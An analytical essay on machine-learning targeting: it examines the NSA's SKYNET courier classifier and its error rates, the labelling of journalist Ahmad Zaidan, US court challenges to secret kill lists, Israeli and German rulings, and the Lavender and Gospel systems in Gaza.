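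For each phone they calculated 80 features of its user's routine, contacts and travel. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, which was higher for couriers' phones than for typical Pakistani phones. Another was the average number of incoming calls a day. The second presentation lists other behaviour that the wider SKYNET programme treated as suspicious, including frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips and visits to airports. Daran, the phone repairer in the earlier example, would match at least two of these.

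The *HIMR Data Mining Research Problem Book* (September 2011), a research guide from GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, describes *contact chaining* as the most common way of finding suspects. An analyst starts from a known suspect's phone, looks at the people the suspect talks to, and then at the people they talk to. The engineers of the SKYNET courier search deliberately left this method out. A man could therefore score highly without ever having called anyone under suspicion, as long as he used his phone the way couriers did.

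To learn what that way was, the software had seven examples. Each was a phone number paired with the identity number of a SIM card, which some other part of the agency had supplied as belonging to a courier for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. (News reports turned these into seven known terrorists, but the slides don't rule out that one man used two of the phones.)

The first method was to average the couriers' features and look for other phones close to the average. It worked poorly. Depending on which features were used, a threshold low enough to catch half of the known couriers also caught 20% or 43% of everyone else.

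The engineers then tried a *random forest*, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples, and at each branch it picks the most useful question about a few randomly chosen features. Each tree then classifies the phone, and the share of trees that label it a courier's can serve as its score. According to GCHQ, the NSA was a very early adopter of random forests, which tend to be accurate with little adjustment. GCHQ also warned that there is no simple way to explain a random forest's decisions to an analyst.

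To test the forest, the engineers held out one of the seven pairs, trained the software on the other six and a random selection of Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the courier they had left out. They repeated this for each pair, with 100,000 random phones standing in for the general population. They assumed that none of these phones belonged to a courier, which was reasonable because if there were 100 couriers among the 55 million phones, a random 100,000 would include at least one of them only about one time in six.

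### The results

The engineers set the threshold so that the software would miss half of the known couriers, then counted how many ordinary phones it flagged. They also ran the random forest on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the agency had already "tasked", or selected for monitoring.

| Method | Ordinary phones flagged at a 50% miss rate | Tasked phones in the top 500 | Tasked phones in the top 100 |
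|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Random forest trained on the seven pairs | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The extra examples came from the agency's own intelligence reports. The engineers searched one office's reports for the word "courier", pulled out the phone numbers, dropped the landlines and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. A number could appear in such a report because it belonged to a courier, his brother or a man an analyst had briefly suspected. Filtering by travel also meant that the engineers chose the new examples partly for the behaviour the software was supposed to discover.

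With these examples, the false alarm rate fell from 180 phones in 100,000 to about eight. The *mean reciprocal rank*, which is higher when held-out couriers come nearer the top of the list, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. The closing slide gives the improved false alarm rate alongside a rank of "~1/10", which is the earlier model's result.

### From an error rate to a number of people

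As in Daran's province, precision depends on how many real targets there are. Nobody has published the number of couriers, so the table uses two guesses. In both cases, the software finds half of the couriers among 55 million phones.

| Couriers in the population | Couriers found | False alarms at 0.18% | Precision at 0.18% | False alarms at 0.008% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
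| 100 | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% | 4,400 | 10% |

If there were 100 couriers, the better model would flag 4,450 phones, and about 99 of every 100 would not belong to couriers. With 1,000 couriers, nine out of ten flags would still be wrong. Half of the flags would be right only if Pakistan had about 8,800 couriers, all carrying phones.

The same problem comes up wherever a government searches a whole population for a few people. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) estimates that if the European Union's screening of air passengers were 99.9% accurate, it would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year. SKYNET's better false-positive rate, 0.008%, was less than a tenth of the error rate in that example. In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (2017), Hosni and Vulpiani remark that this rate would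 be exceptionally good for a spam filter, but far from good if a mistake can lead to a false accusation of terrorism or to a death.

Even with a precision of 1%, the software could have been useful for intelligence work, since it would have cut 55 million phones down to a few thousand. But GCHQ's guide suggests that analysts would have had trouble with such a list. According to the guide, an analyst with three leads, one of them probably of interest, might have time to follow it up. A list of 300 with five of interest, a precision of 1.7%, "is not much use to them". GCHQ sent copies of the guide to R6, the NSA research group that took part in SKYNET.

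### What seven examples can establish

These figures assume that both measured rates are accurate, but the miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only seven couriers. To miss half of the couriers, the engineers in effect had to set the threshold near the median score of the seven. Even if the seven were a random sample of all couriers, the 95% range for the share that such a threshold would catch is 18% to 82%. With 100 couriers in the country, precision at the lower false alarm rate could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.8%.

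The false alarm rate is more reliable because it came from 100,000 phones, but it is based on only eight false alarms. Another random sample of 100,000 could easily have produced four or fifteen, which would put the total for all 55 million phones anywhere between about 2,200 and 8,250.

Having many features and few examples also causes *overfitting*, in which software learns accidental patterns in its training data. Hosni and Vulpiani thought SKYNET was at high risk of it. Suppose the 80 features were unrelated to being a courier and to each other. On any one feature, six couriers would all fall in the same half of the population by chance one time in 32, so two or three of the 80 features would seem to distinguish couriers. Holding out the seventh courier for testing is a sensible safeguard, because an accidental pattern will often fail on him.

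Testing the forest on a held-out courier doesn't guard against a trait that the seven known couriers shared but others lacked. If all seven worked for the same few leaders and travelled the same road between Peshawar and Lahore, the forest would learn that pattern, and the held-out courier would match it every time. The test measures how much the seven resembled one another. Couriers the agency never found may have behaved quite differently from the seven it did find.

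GCHQ had the same shortage. Its guide reports that this type of machine learning had "surprisingly little impact" at the agency, mainly because examples with known answers were so hard to assemble. Labelling took a lot of work, the right label was often uncertain, and engineers would have to retrain any model periodically because people's behaviour changed.

### Checking secret judgements against each other

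When the engineers ran the random forest on phone records from the whole of Pakistan, they had no independent facts to check the result against. They instead counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring, found 21, and concluded that they were "on the right track".

This check used an earlier secret judgement as ground truth. Someone at the agency had decided, on classified evidence, that a phone was worth monitoring, and the software was scored as correct if it flagged the same phone. If the earlier analyst had been wrong about a man, the software was still scored as correct for flagging him.

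Tasking is also a much broader category than "courier". The random-choice figure of 0.64 in 500 implies that the agency was already monitoring roughly 70,000 of the 55 million phones. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list of tasked high scorers included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". An intelligence agency may have good reasons to monitor all of them, but a Pakistani intelligence officer in the top 500 counted towards the 21 whether or not he had ever carried a message for al-Qaeda.

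The other 479 phones could hardly count against the software, because the engineers treated high-scoring phones that the agency was not monitoring as discoveries. They wrote on one slide that they had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". They took high-scoring phones that the agency was monitoring as confirmation of the method. Apart from finding too few of these, they described no result that they would have treated as a failure.

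Still, the 21 are 33 times as many as random choice would produce, so the forest had probably learned something about how monitored people use their phones. It is hard to tell how much, because the slides don't mention removing the training examples before the count. The agency was very likely monitoring the seven couriers already, along with many of the phones from the "courier" reports. A forest trained on those phones would rank them near the top, which could explain part of the rise from 5 to 21. The same reports may also have contained the seven couriers' numbers, in which case a courier held out for testing could have slipped back into the training data. That would make the 0.008% too low.

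### Ahmad Zaidan

The one result the engineers showed by name was the highest scorer among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It "probably" belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian who was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The ranking on the slide covers only those phones, although some later accounts called him the top scorer in all of Pakistan. The slide includes his photograph and his number in the US government's terrorist watch list. It describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, with "works for Al Jazeera" on the last line.

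Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. His job adequately explains the phone records, since he had interviewed bin Laden more than once, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son, received al-Qaeda's tapes and travelled constantly to meet militants. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) warned against treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism, particularly in Pakistan, where reporters routinely interview militants.

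The software's result can be defended, because it was designed to find people who moved like couriers, and Zaidan did. Hosni and Vulpiani accept that he was "linked" to al-Qaeda in the sense that any reporter who interviews its leader is. They doubt that a classifier could ever distinguish this kind of link from active support for the group's aims. The records show where a man's phone went and whom he called, and a reporter who collects a tape from a militant leaves much the same trail as a messenger who delivers one.

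If Zaidan is telling the truth, the mistake was in the label, which he had been given before SKYNET ranked him. The Intercept inferred from his watch-list number that the government already had a file on him. The presentation contains no evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain the claim. The engineers accepted the label and used Zaidan to demonstrate what SKYNET could do. The same slide named his employer, which was the obvious innocent explanation, but apparently nobody questioned the label because of it.

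The US already held better evidence about Zaidan. In May 2011, a year before the slides, US forces took files from bin Laden's house that included his letters about a documentary Zaidan was planning. Bin Laden told his deputies to get the journalist's questions, to stay out of how the programme was run, and not to let him interview the family. He also worried that the Americans might be following Zaidan to find al-Qaeda. He would hardly have written this way about a member of his own organisation.

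In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said he had published all his interviews, lived openly in Islamabad and had good relations with the US ambassador. He said anyone who objected to his work could have asked him about it. He was now afraid: "If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you." He later sued the US government over his suspected place on a kill list.

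Zaidan learned of the label through a leak, and he was well known enough for colleagues to vouch for him. *The Problem with Unidentified Drone Victims* (2015), a post on the national-security blog emptywheel, drew attention to people who had neither advantage. Software like SKYNET improves only if someone corrects its errors. If the military records unidentified dead men as enemies, as it reportedly did in Operation Haymaker, a strike on an innocent man cannot correct the data and may add another false example.

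### Patrick Ball's criticism and the replies

SKYNET became widely known in February 2016, when Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article suggesting that many of the people America had killed on the basis of metadata may have been innocent. Its main expert was Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) repeats his criticism that there were very few known terrorists to train the program on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing, its assessment was "completely bullshit".

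Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes how the software saw six of the known patterns and had to find the seventh. Ball's remark therefore does not apply to the 0.18% result, although it may apply to the 0.008% one if the couriers' numbers were in the intelligence reports. He made a more careful criticism to SC Magazine, saying that random forests are a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data were too few and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate. The slides support this criticism well.

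The other replies concern how the agency used the scores. In the same magazine Jim Treinen, a security researcher at ProtectWise, agreed that so few examples could make the results look too good, but thought the algorithm was more likely advisory. He expected human analysts to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". The second NSA presentation supports his view. It lists the courier models as one of many kinds of analysis and assigns a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities. But the follow-up work it describes was mostly a search for meetings, travelling companions and shared handsets in the same kind of phone data. An analyst doing that work would have learned more about Zaidan's travels but nothing about his profession.

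The software produced a ranking, but the figures of 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms assume a fixed threshold and a government that acts on every phone above it. The engineers looked at the top 100 and the top 500, and nothing suggests that anyone planned to pursue thousands of people. This is a fair objection to headlines about thousands of innocent victims, but it also means that the published error rates don't describe the part of the list that matters. The top 500 of 55 million phones is about one phone in 110,000, and the test used only 100,000 phones, too few to measure how often the software is wrong among the highest-ranked phones. If the test result did carry over, about 4,400 ordinary phones would outrank the typical courier, and an analyst who stopped at 500 would never reach him. The count of tasked phones is the only published evidence of accuracy for the part of the list that analysts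 would actually read.

The slides also describe an experiment. The last slide describes the results as preliminary, with much left to do. The NSA may have improved, replaced or dropped the model. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about SKYNET.

No published document connects a SKYNET score to a strike. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was speaking about metadata in general. A courier is also often more useful alive, as the search for bin Laden had shown. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* credits Martin Robbins of the Guardian with asking whether SKYNET was used in targeting at all, and considers it much more likely that such analysis was one source among several than that it selected targets alone.

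The article argues that a flag from such a program is not inherently different in law from an informant's tip. Either can be wrong, and what matters is how much weight the people deciding on a strike give it. Officers can ask an informant how he knows, though, which they can't do with a random forest. The article also points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target, so even a correctly identified courier would need a further legal judgement. It warns that a military that builds elaborate tools for finding targets, but nothing comparable for recognising civilians, may come to underestimate how much further checking would help. How much weight anyone gave SKYNET's scores, and whether anyone outside the programme ever tested them, remains secret.

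## Court challenges to secret kill lists

In March 2017, two journalists sued the US government: Ahmad Zaidan of Al Jazeera, whom NSA engineers had used to demonstrate SKYNET, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who covered the rebels in Syria. Both men believed that officials had put them on a list of people whom American forces could kill. They asked a federal court in Washington to have their names removed, and argued that they should have had a chance to answer the evidence before they were listed.

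Kareem's evidence was five explosions in the summer of 2016; he had no leaked slide. Two strikes hit his news organisation's office in Idlib. Another hit the spot near Aleppo where he had been setting up an interview, while he was on a nearby hill. A missile destroyed one of his team's vehicles and flipped over the one he was sitting in. In August, a blast went off a few yards from his car. Chesney (2018), in *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF*, mentions an allegation that Kareem acts as a propagandist for jihadists. Kareem denied any association with al-Qaeda, and propaganda alone would not normally make a civilian a lawful target.

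### The 2018 ruling

American federal courts can hear only real disputes, so a plaintiff must have *standing*. He must have suffered an injury or face an imminent one, the defendant must have caused it, and the court must be able to remedy it. At the start of a case, he only has to allege facts that make standing plausible, and the judge assumes that those facts are true.

Zaidan failed this test in *Zaidan v. Trump*, which Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in June 2018. The government argued that he could not rely on a classified document, even one that anyone could read online. Collyer let him cite the document and accepted for the sake of argument that SKYNET had listed him as a potential terrorist. But he had not named anyone on that list whom the United States had attacked. She wrote that to rule for him, she would have to find it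 plausible that everyone on the SKYNET list was also on the kill list. Zaidan did not appeal.

On the published evidence, this was a fair reading of the ranking. Collyer did not discuss the slide's description of Zaidan as a member of al-Qaeda, which is better evidence than the ranking because membership could make someone a target. Still, as Chesney points out, the government's terrorist watch list is far longer than its list of people to kill or capture, and most people labeled this way were presumably only on the watch list.

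Collyer found that Kareem did have standing. The government said his narrow escapes more likely resulted from his choice to report from a country at war, but she answered that a plaintiff's account of the facts only needs to be plausible, even if another is more likely.

She then dismissed three of his six claims under the *political question* doctrine, which keeps judges from deciding matters that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the President. Kareem said officials had broken President Obama's 2013 guidance on the use of force. Collyer found that the guidance gave officials steps to follow but no test for whether a person could be listed, so she had no standard for reviewing their decision. She contrasted it with the statute on foreign terrorist organisations, which sets out criteria and gives a designated group 30 days to go to court. An organisation on the State Department's public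 list therefore has a statutory right to seek judicial review that a person on a secret kill list lacks. Kareem later asked for the same protection for individuals, and Collyer replied that such remedies had to come from Congress.

The judge dismissed Kareem's claims under the war crimes statute, the executive order against assassination and other laws because she could not decide them without judging whether his listing was proper. She let his constitutional claims proceed. As a citizen, Kareem was asking to be heard before the government tried to kill him, and she thought a court could decide whether he had that right without second-guessing any strike.

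Chesney accepted that courts could hear such a claim but thought parts of the reasoning were weak. Collyer had distinguished an earlier case partly because officials had made this decision in Washington, far from the battlefield, and Chesney did not see why their location mattered. He also noted that prisoners can use habeas corpus to make a jailer justify their detention. The law has no precise equivalent for someone the government is trying to kill.

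### Al-Aulaqi and bin Ali Jaber

The earlier case concerned Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric in hiding in Yemen. The government had publicly sanctioned him in July 2010 for helping al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, and unnamed officials had told reporters that he was on the kill lists of the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command. His father sued to prevent the government from killing him. The father alleged that officials were applying "secret criteria" and asked the court to order their disclosure. The government neither confirmed nor denied that it had authorised the killing.

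In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit. One obstacle was that the father was suing on his son's behalf. According to Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama (D.D.C. Dec. 7, 2010) (dismissing suit)* (2010), such a "next friend" must show that the person cannot go to court himself and that the friend is truly dedicated to his interests. Bates found that the father had shown neither. The government had said that the law would forbid killing al-Aulaqi if he surrendered peacefully, and al-Aulaqi had said that he would never surrender.

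That reasoning fits a man who knows he is wanted. Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010) objected that in any later case the President could escape review by saying nothing. A reader replied that Bates had used the possibility of surrender only to decide whether the father could sue, not whether courts could review such killings at all. The reply is right, but it doesn't help someone who has never been told he is wanted.

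On the political question, Bates said he would have to determine how closely al-Aulaqi was tied to the Yemeni branch, how closely the branch was tied to al-Qaeda, whether al-Aulaqi was an imminent threat, and whether anything short of killing him would work. He thought judges had no standards for answering these questions. He called it "somewhat unsettling" that the executive could decide alone to kill a citizen abroad, and he asked why the government needed a judge's approval to put such a citizen under electronic surveillance but not to kill him. A drone killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011. His father sued again, this time for damages, and in 2014 Collyer held that a court could hear the claim but that the law gave him no remedy.

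Foreigners have even less chance in American courts. On 29 August 2012, in the Yemeni village of Khashamir, missiles killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda a few days earlier, and his relative Waleed, a policeman. Three strangers had come looking for Salem, and he had taken Waleed along for protection. The family believed the strangers were the targets of a signature strike based on metadata. A Yemeni security official later offered a relative $100,000 and said it came from the United States, but withdrew that statement when the family asked for it in writing.

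In *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (Brown, 2017), the appeals court in Washington assumed that all of this was true and still dismissed the case. It relied on its earlier decision about El-Shifa, a factory in Sudan that the United States had destroyed as a suspected chemical-weapons plant and whose owners said it made medicine. Under that precedent, a court may decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether an attack was "mistaken and not justified", which was what the family wanted to know. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2017, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

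Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one criticising the precedent she had applied, *El-Shifa*. She argued that it made sense for a single military response to a rare threat, but was "wholly inadequate" for a standard procedure that the government would repeat hundreds or thousands of times. She did not think anyone else was checking the programme. The executive's own oversight boards seemed to her more interested in excusing agencies than in holding them to account, and she wrote that "congressional oversight is a joke". But she thought judges were too slow and too bound by precedent to do the job, and called on Congress and the President to create "precise avenues for accountability".

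Her opinion also quoted a brief by three Air Force veterans, Brandon Bryant, Lisa Ling and Cian Westmoreland, who said they had seen "widespread and deliberate misclassification" of deaths as enemy kills, often when the targets were unknown. The Intercept relied on one anonymous source for its account of that practice in Operation Haymaker. Three named witnesses make the account considerably more believable, although no court tested what they said.

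### The state secrets privilege

After the 2018 ruling, Kareem and the government spent two months trying to settle. The government offered to read a written submission from him, in case anyone had decided or was considering whether to target him. He declined and asked to see the information it already had, so that he could rebut it. He then sought evidence on whether he was a target and why, what process officials had used, and whether the five strikes had been attempts to kill him.

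The government responded by invoking the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must claim the privilege personally. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger of such harm and, if there is, whether the case can continue without the evidence. The judge must examine the claim more closely when the plaintiff needs the evidence, but that need can never outweigh a valid claim.

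In September 2019, in *Kareem v. Haspel*, Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the government's claim of state secrets privilege after reading public and classified declarations by the acting Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. No court had previously ruled on the privilege in a targeted-killing case. Collyer had earlier found it plausible that Kareem was on the kill list, but she dismissed the case because he now had to prove it and only the government had the evidence.

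The government had good reasons for refusing to say whether someone was a target. A man who learns that he is one can change his phone, his car and where he sleeps. Even telling him that the government has information about him may endanger a source, because if only four people knew where he was last Tuesday, he can work out which of them talked. The government also can't safely tell everyone who is not on the list that they are not on it, because its silence about anyone else would then amount to a "yes". An armed group could find out which of its members were safe by having them sue. Secret hearings would not fully solve this, since an order to remove someone from the list would reveal that he had been on it. Al-Aulaqi's case shows that some people who want to know are not innocent bystanders.

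These arguments are strongest for the list and the sources. They are weaker for the general criteria, since the government had published most of the 2013 guidance. They also don't fully explain why nobody could argue Kareem's side in private. He proposed using the Classified Information Procedures Act, under which courts in criminal trials protect secrets by replacing documents with summaries or limiting who sees them. Collyer rejected this because Kareem's suit was civil. In a criminal case, the government must disclose what the defence needs or drop the charges. Kareem would have had a right to see the material evidence in some form if prosecutors had charged him with terrorism, but he had no such right in a suit alleging that the government was trying to kill him without charge.

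He also argued that his right to life should override the privilege, that the government had already admitted putting a citizen on the list, and that earlier cases had concerned past wrongs while he was trying to prevent a future one. Collyer agreed that the last point made his case different. But she held that the privilege was absolute even against constitutional claims, and that disclosing one target did not oblige the government to disclose others.

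The offer to read a submission was more useful than Kareem's refusal suggests. If officials had mistaken a reporter for a militant, a list of his interviews, employers and travel dates might have led them to correct the file. But he would have had to guess what he was accused of. Without knowing the accusation, Daran, the phone repairer, might well send the air force ten pages about his politics and never mention his SIM cards.

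### The appeal

Kareem appealed, and in January 2021 the appeals court ordered dismissal on a different ground. Henderson (2021), in *Kareem v. Haspel*, held that Kareem had never had standing. Because he wanted to prevent a future attack, he had to show that one was "certainly impending", and his only basis for that was the five strikes. He therefore needed facts suggesting that the United States had carried out at least one of them and aimed it at him.

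Judge Karen Henderson found that the complaint did not plausibly show that the United States had carried out the strikes or that they had targeted Kareem. Syrian and Russian aircraft were also bombing the area. The complaint said that a drone had fired a Hellfire missile, a type that American drones carry, but on appeal Kareem's lawyers said only that it "appeared to be" one and admitted they could not be certain. Henderson thought pro-government forces were the likelier attackers, since Kareem worked for an outlet that gave the rebels a voice and the Syrian government routinely killed journalists. In each strike, other people were nearby or the missile hit an office, so Kareem was not necessarily the target. If such allegations were enough, she wrote, anyone in a war zone with a phone, some militant contacts and several explosions nearby could sue.

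This is in effect an argument about base rates. Thousands of people in and around Aleppo that summer could have described several near misses, but very few of them can have been on an American list. Henderson was probably right that the five strikes were weak evidence of who had attacked Kareem. Her point about the other people nearby is less convincing. Reporters travel with cameramen and drivers, and militants travel with guards, so hardly anyone targeted by a drone could show that he was alone. Kareem's lawyers asked how anyone could identify who launched a missile while it was coming at him.

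Henderson decided the case on standing, so she did not rule on state secrets or the political question. Her court set aside the 2019 dismissal, so no appeals court has decided whether the privilege can defeat a citizen's claim to a hearing before the government kills him. In November 2021 the Supreme Court declined to take the case without giving a reason. Jennifer Gibson of the campaign group Reprieve said in its *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* that the executive could now kill American citizens and "there is nothing they can do about it". No judge had approved such a power, but the practical result for a citizen in Kareem's position was close to what she described.

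### Does a plaintiff have to prove a secret?

A plaintiff must show that he is on a secret kill list before he can see it. This is hard to do without the list, but the law of standing does not make it impossible. Henderson accepted that a plaintiff may allege what he only believes when the defendant holds the information, as long as he gives facts to support it. A missile fragment with a serial number or a disclosure by an official might be enough.

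Courts have accepted indirect evidence of a secret listing in other settings. *U.S. Supreme Court Refuses to Review Case of Family Who Was Searched*, by lawyers at the Muslim Legal Fund of America, reports that the same appeals court recognised a plaintiff's standing to challenge a watch-list placement that the government had not confirmed. However, a traveller whom American officers repeatedly stop at airports knows who is responsible, while it can be unclear who caused an explosion in Aleppo.

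A plaintiff who had the fragment would then face the state secrets privilege. Collyer's 2019 ruling describes a man with a plausible claim who "cannot show" an injury because the proof is secret. If the next strike kills him, his relatives can easily show an injury, but under *El-Shifa* a court will probably refuse to decide whether the strike was a mistake. Suits for documents avoid these problems because the person asking need not be a target. The ACLU obtained the 2013 guidance this way, and organisations have sued for the legal opinion behind the boat strikes. Such suits can make the rules public, but they are unlikely to reveal whether a particular person is on a list.

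### Courts in Israel and Germany

Israel's Supreme Court faced fewer of these obstacles when it ruled in December 2006 on a challenge to the whole policy of targeted killing, brought by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and a Palestinian organisation. Israeli law lets public-interest groups challenge a policy, so nobody had to show that his name was on a list. The government argued that the matter was not for judges, but the court disagreed because the case concerned the right to life and depended on legal questions such as who counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. Brown's separate opinion cited a commentary that called the ruling the "world's first judicial decision on targeted killings".

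The court allowed the practice only under certain conditions. Before attacking a person, forces must have thoroughly verified information about his identity and activities, and they must arrest him instead where feasible. Harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After each attack, an independent inquiry must examine the circumstances and whether the identification was accurate. The court said that a person who drives fighters to an attack takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who sells them food or medicine does not, which would protect Daran too.

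These rules leave the list and the evidence secret. They depend on the state to investigate itself honestly, and a Palestinian family would still struggle to learn what investigators had read. But they deal with a problem that the American judges treated as nearly insoluble. Bates doubted that a court could assess a threat in real time. The Israeli court mostly didn't try to, instead placing much of the checking after the strike, when surprise no longer matters and the facts are easier to establish.

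The bin Ali Jaber family also sued in Germany. Signals for American drones pass through a relay station at Ramstein, a US air base there, so the relatives argued that Germany had to make sure the strikes were lawful. A court in Münster partly agreed in 2019, but a higher court reversed its judgment in 2020. On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that another state is systematically violating international law. The court did not find such a danger in this case and gave the German government considerable room to judge whether the American view of the law was defensible.

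The family lost in both countries, but the German judges examined the legal standards behind the strikes, which the American court had declined to do. Their test can still miss a state that has a defensible definition of a lawful target but applies it badly, and a family affected by one strike can hardly show how often that happens.

### What a machine-generated nomination would change

Software could supply the link that Zaidan lacked if a force sent a model's highest scorers straight to its target list. A leaked manual describing this process might then make it plausible that a high scorer was on the list. That person would still need a leak to learn their score. People flagged by software generally don't know it, and most will have less reason than Zaidan to suspect it.

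The political question doctrine might also apply differently. Brown objected that *El-Shifa* treats a routine as if it were a single decision, and a threshold is a routine because it applies the same rule to everyone in the data. Whether officials may put a citizen on a kill list because of a score alone looks more like a question about legal authority than one about the wisdom of a strike. But if analysts added even a little evidence of their own, the government could argue that a court would again be reviewing a military judgement.

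Automated nomination would make it harder to hold a useful hearing. Kareem wanted to rebut the facts against him. A person who could rebut a claim that he met a certain commander in May can do little with a finding that 80 features of his phone use resemble those of seven couriers. To contest the resulting score, he or a cleared lawyer would need to know how often similar scores are wrong, which an ordinary intelligence file would not contain.

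The state secrets privilege would be at least as strong an obstacle as before. The government could reasonably argue that people who knew which features raised their scores would change their habits to lower them. Disclosing an overall error rate would reveal much less, and that rate would be the most useful figure for a family trying to show the German court a systematic violation. But a force would have to measure the rate first, and no American court has yet required that.

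## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Before the Israeli military let its officers rely automatically on Lavender, a program that picks out suspected militants, it reportedly measured how often the program was wrong. Six Israeli intelligence officers described the check anonymously in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of their account.

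### Who became a target after 7 October

The military turned to software after it broadened its definition of a "human target". In earlier wars in Gaza, the officers said, the term meant a senior commander whom forces were allowed to kill at home even with civilians nearby. Before each killing, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his house and work out when he was home, which was manageable for a few dozen names. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The military then designated every member of Hamas's military wing, of any rank, as a human target. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so it had no ready list of them.

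Politicians were also pressing for more strikes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a newspaper's account of a cabinet discussion held about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel, who regards the war as genocide (an accusation Israel rejects), credits AI with overcoming the shortage of approved targets.

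### Buildings

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other places as targets. Its existence is not in dispute. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the system helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the IDF's stated aim of a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A match is reassuring only if the analyst reaches a view independently, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, would also produce one.

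Seven current and former intelligence personnel described the IDF's targets in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023. Some were ordinary military targets or tunnels. Others were the homes of suspected militants, or "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings such as banks and universities. By the IDF's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets. Three sources said the IDF hit such buildings to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

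Both statements could be true, because the sources said that a power target always contained something linked to Hamas, perhaps half a floor, and one former official said that every building in Gaza does. If so, software could apply this criterion without error and still nominate every building. The legal test for a military objective is much narrower. The number of power targets that the Gospel proposed is not public.

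### People

According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include changing phones every few months, moving house often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

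Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, published a legal analysis of Lavender in June 2026. In Woodcock and Rehak's interview about it, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak describes Lavender's method as *positive-unlabelled learning*. The engineers start with some people they are confident are militants and many others about whom they know nothing, and the software measures how closely each of the others resembles the known militants. SKYNET's engineers could treat random phones as innocent because couriers were so rare. In Gaza, militants made up about one person in 50 by the military's later count, so some of the unlabelled people are certain to be militants. A post at the Lieber Institute, relying on media reports, instead describes ordinary supervised learning from labelled examples. Neither description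 comes from anyone who has inspected the software.

A second program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had flagged and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The officers said the military preferred to strike there, usually at night, because it was easier to link a man to his house than to any place where he might be fighting.

### The officers and the spokesmen

| | What the officers said | What the military said |
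|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people by likely membership | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| People flagged | About 37,000 at the peak | No such kill list exists |
| Human check on junior targets | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was a man | An analyst independently verifies every target |
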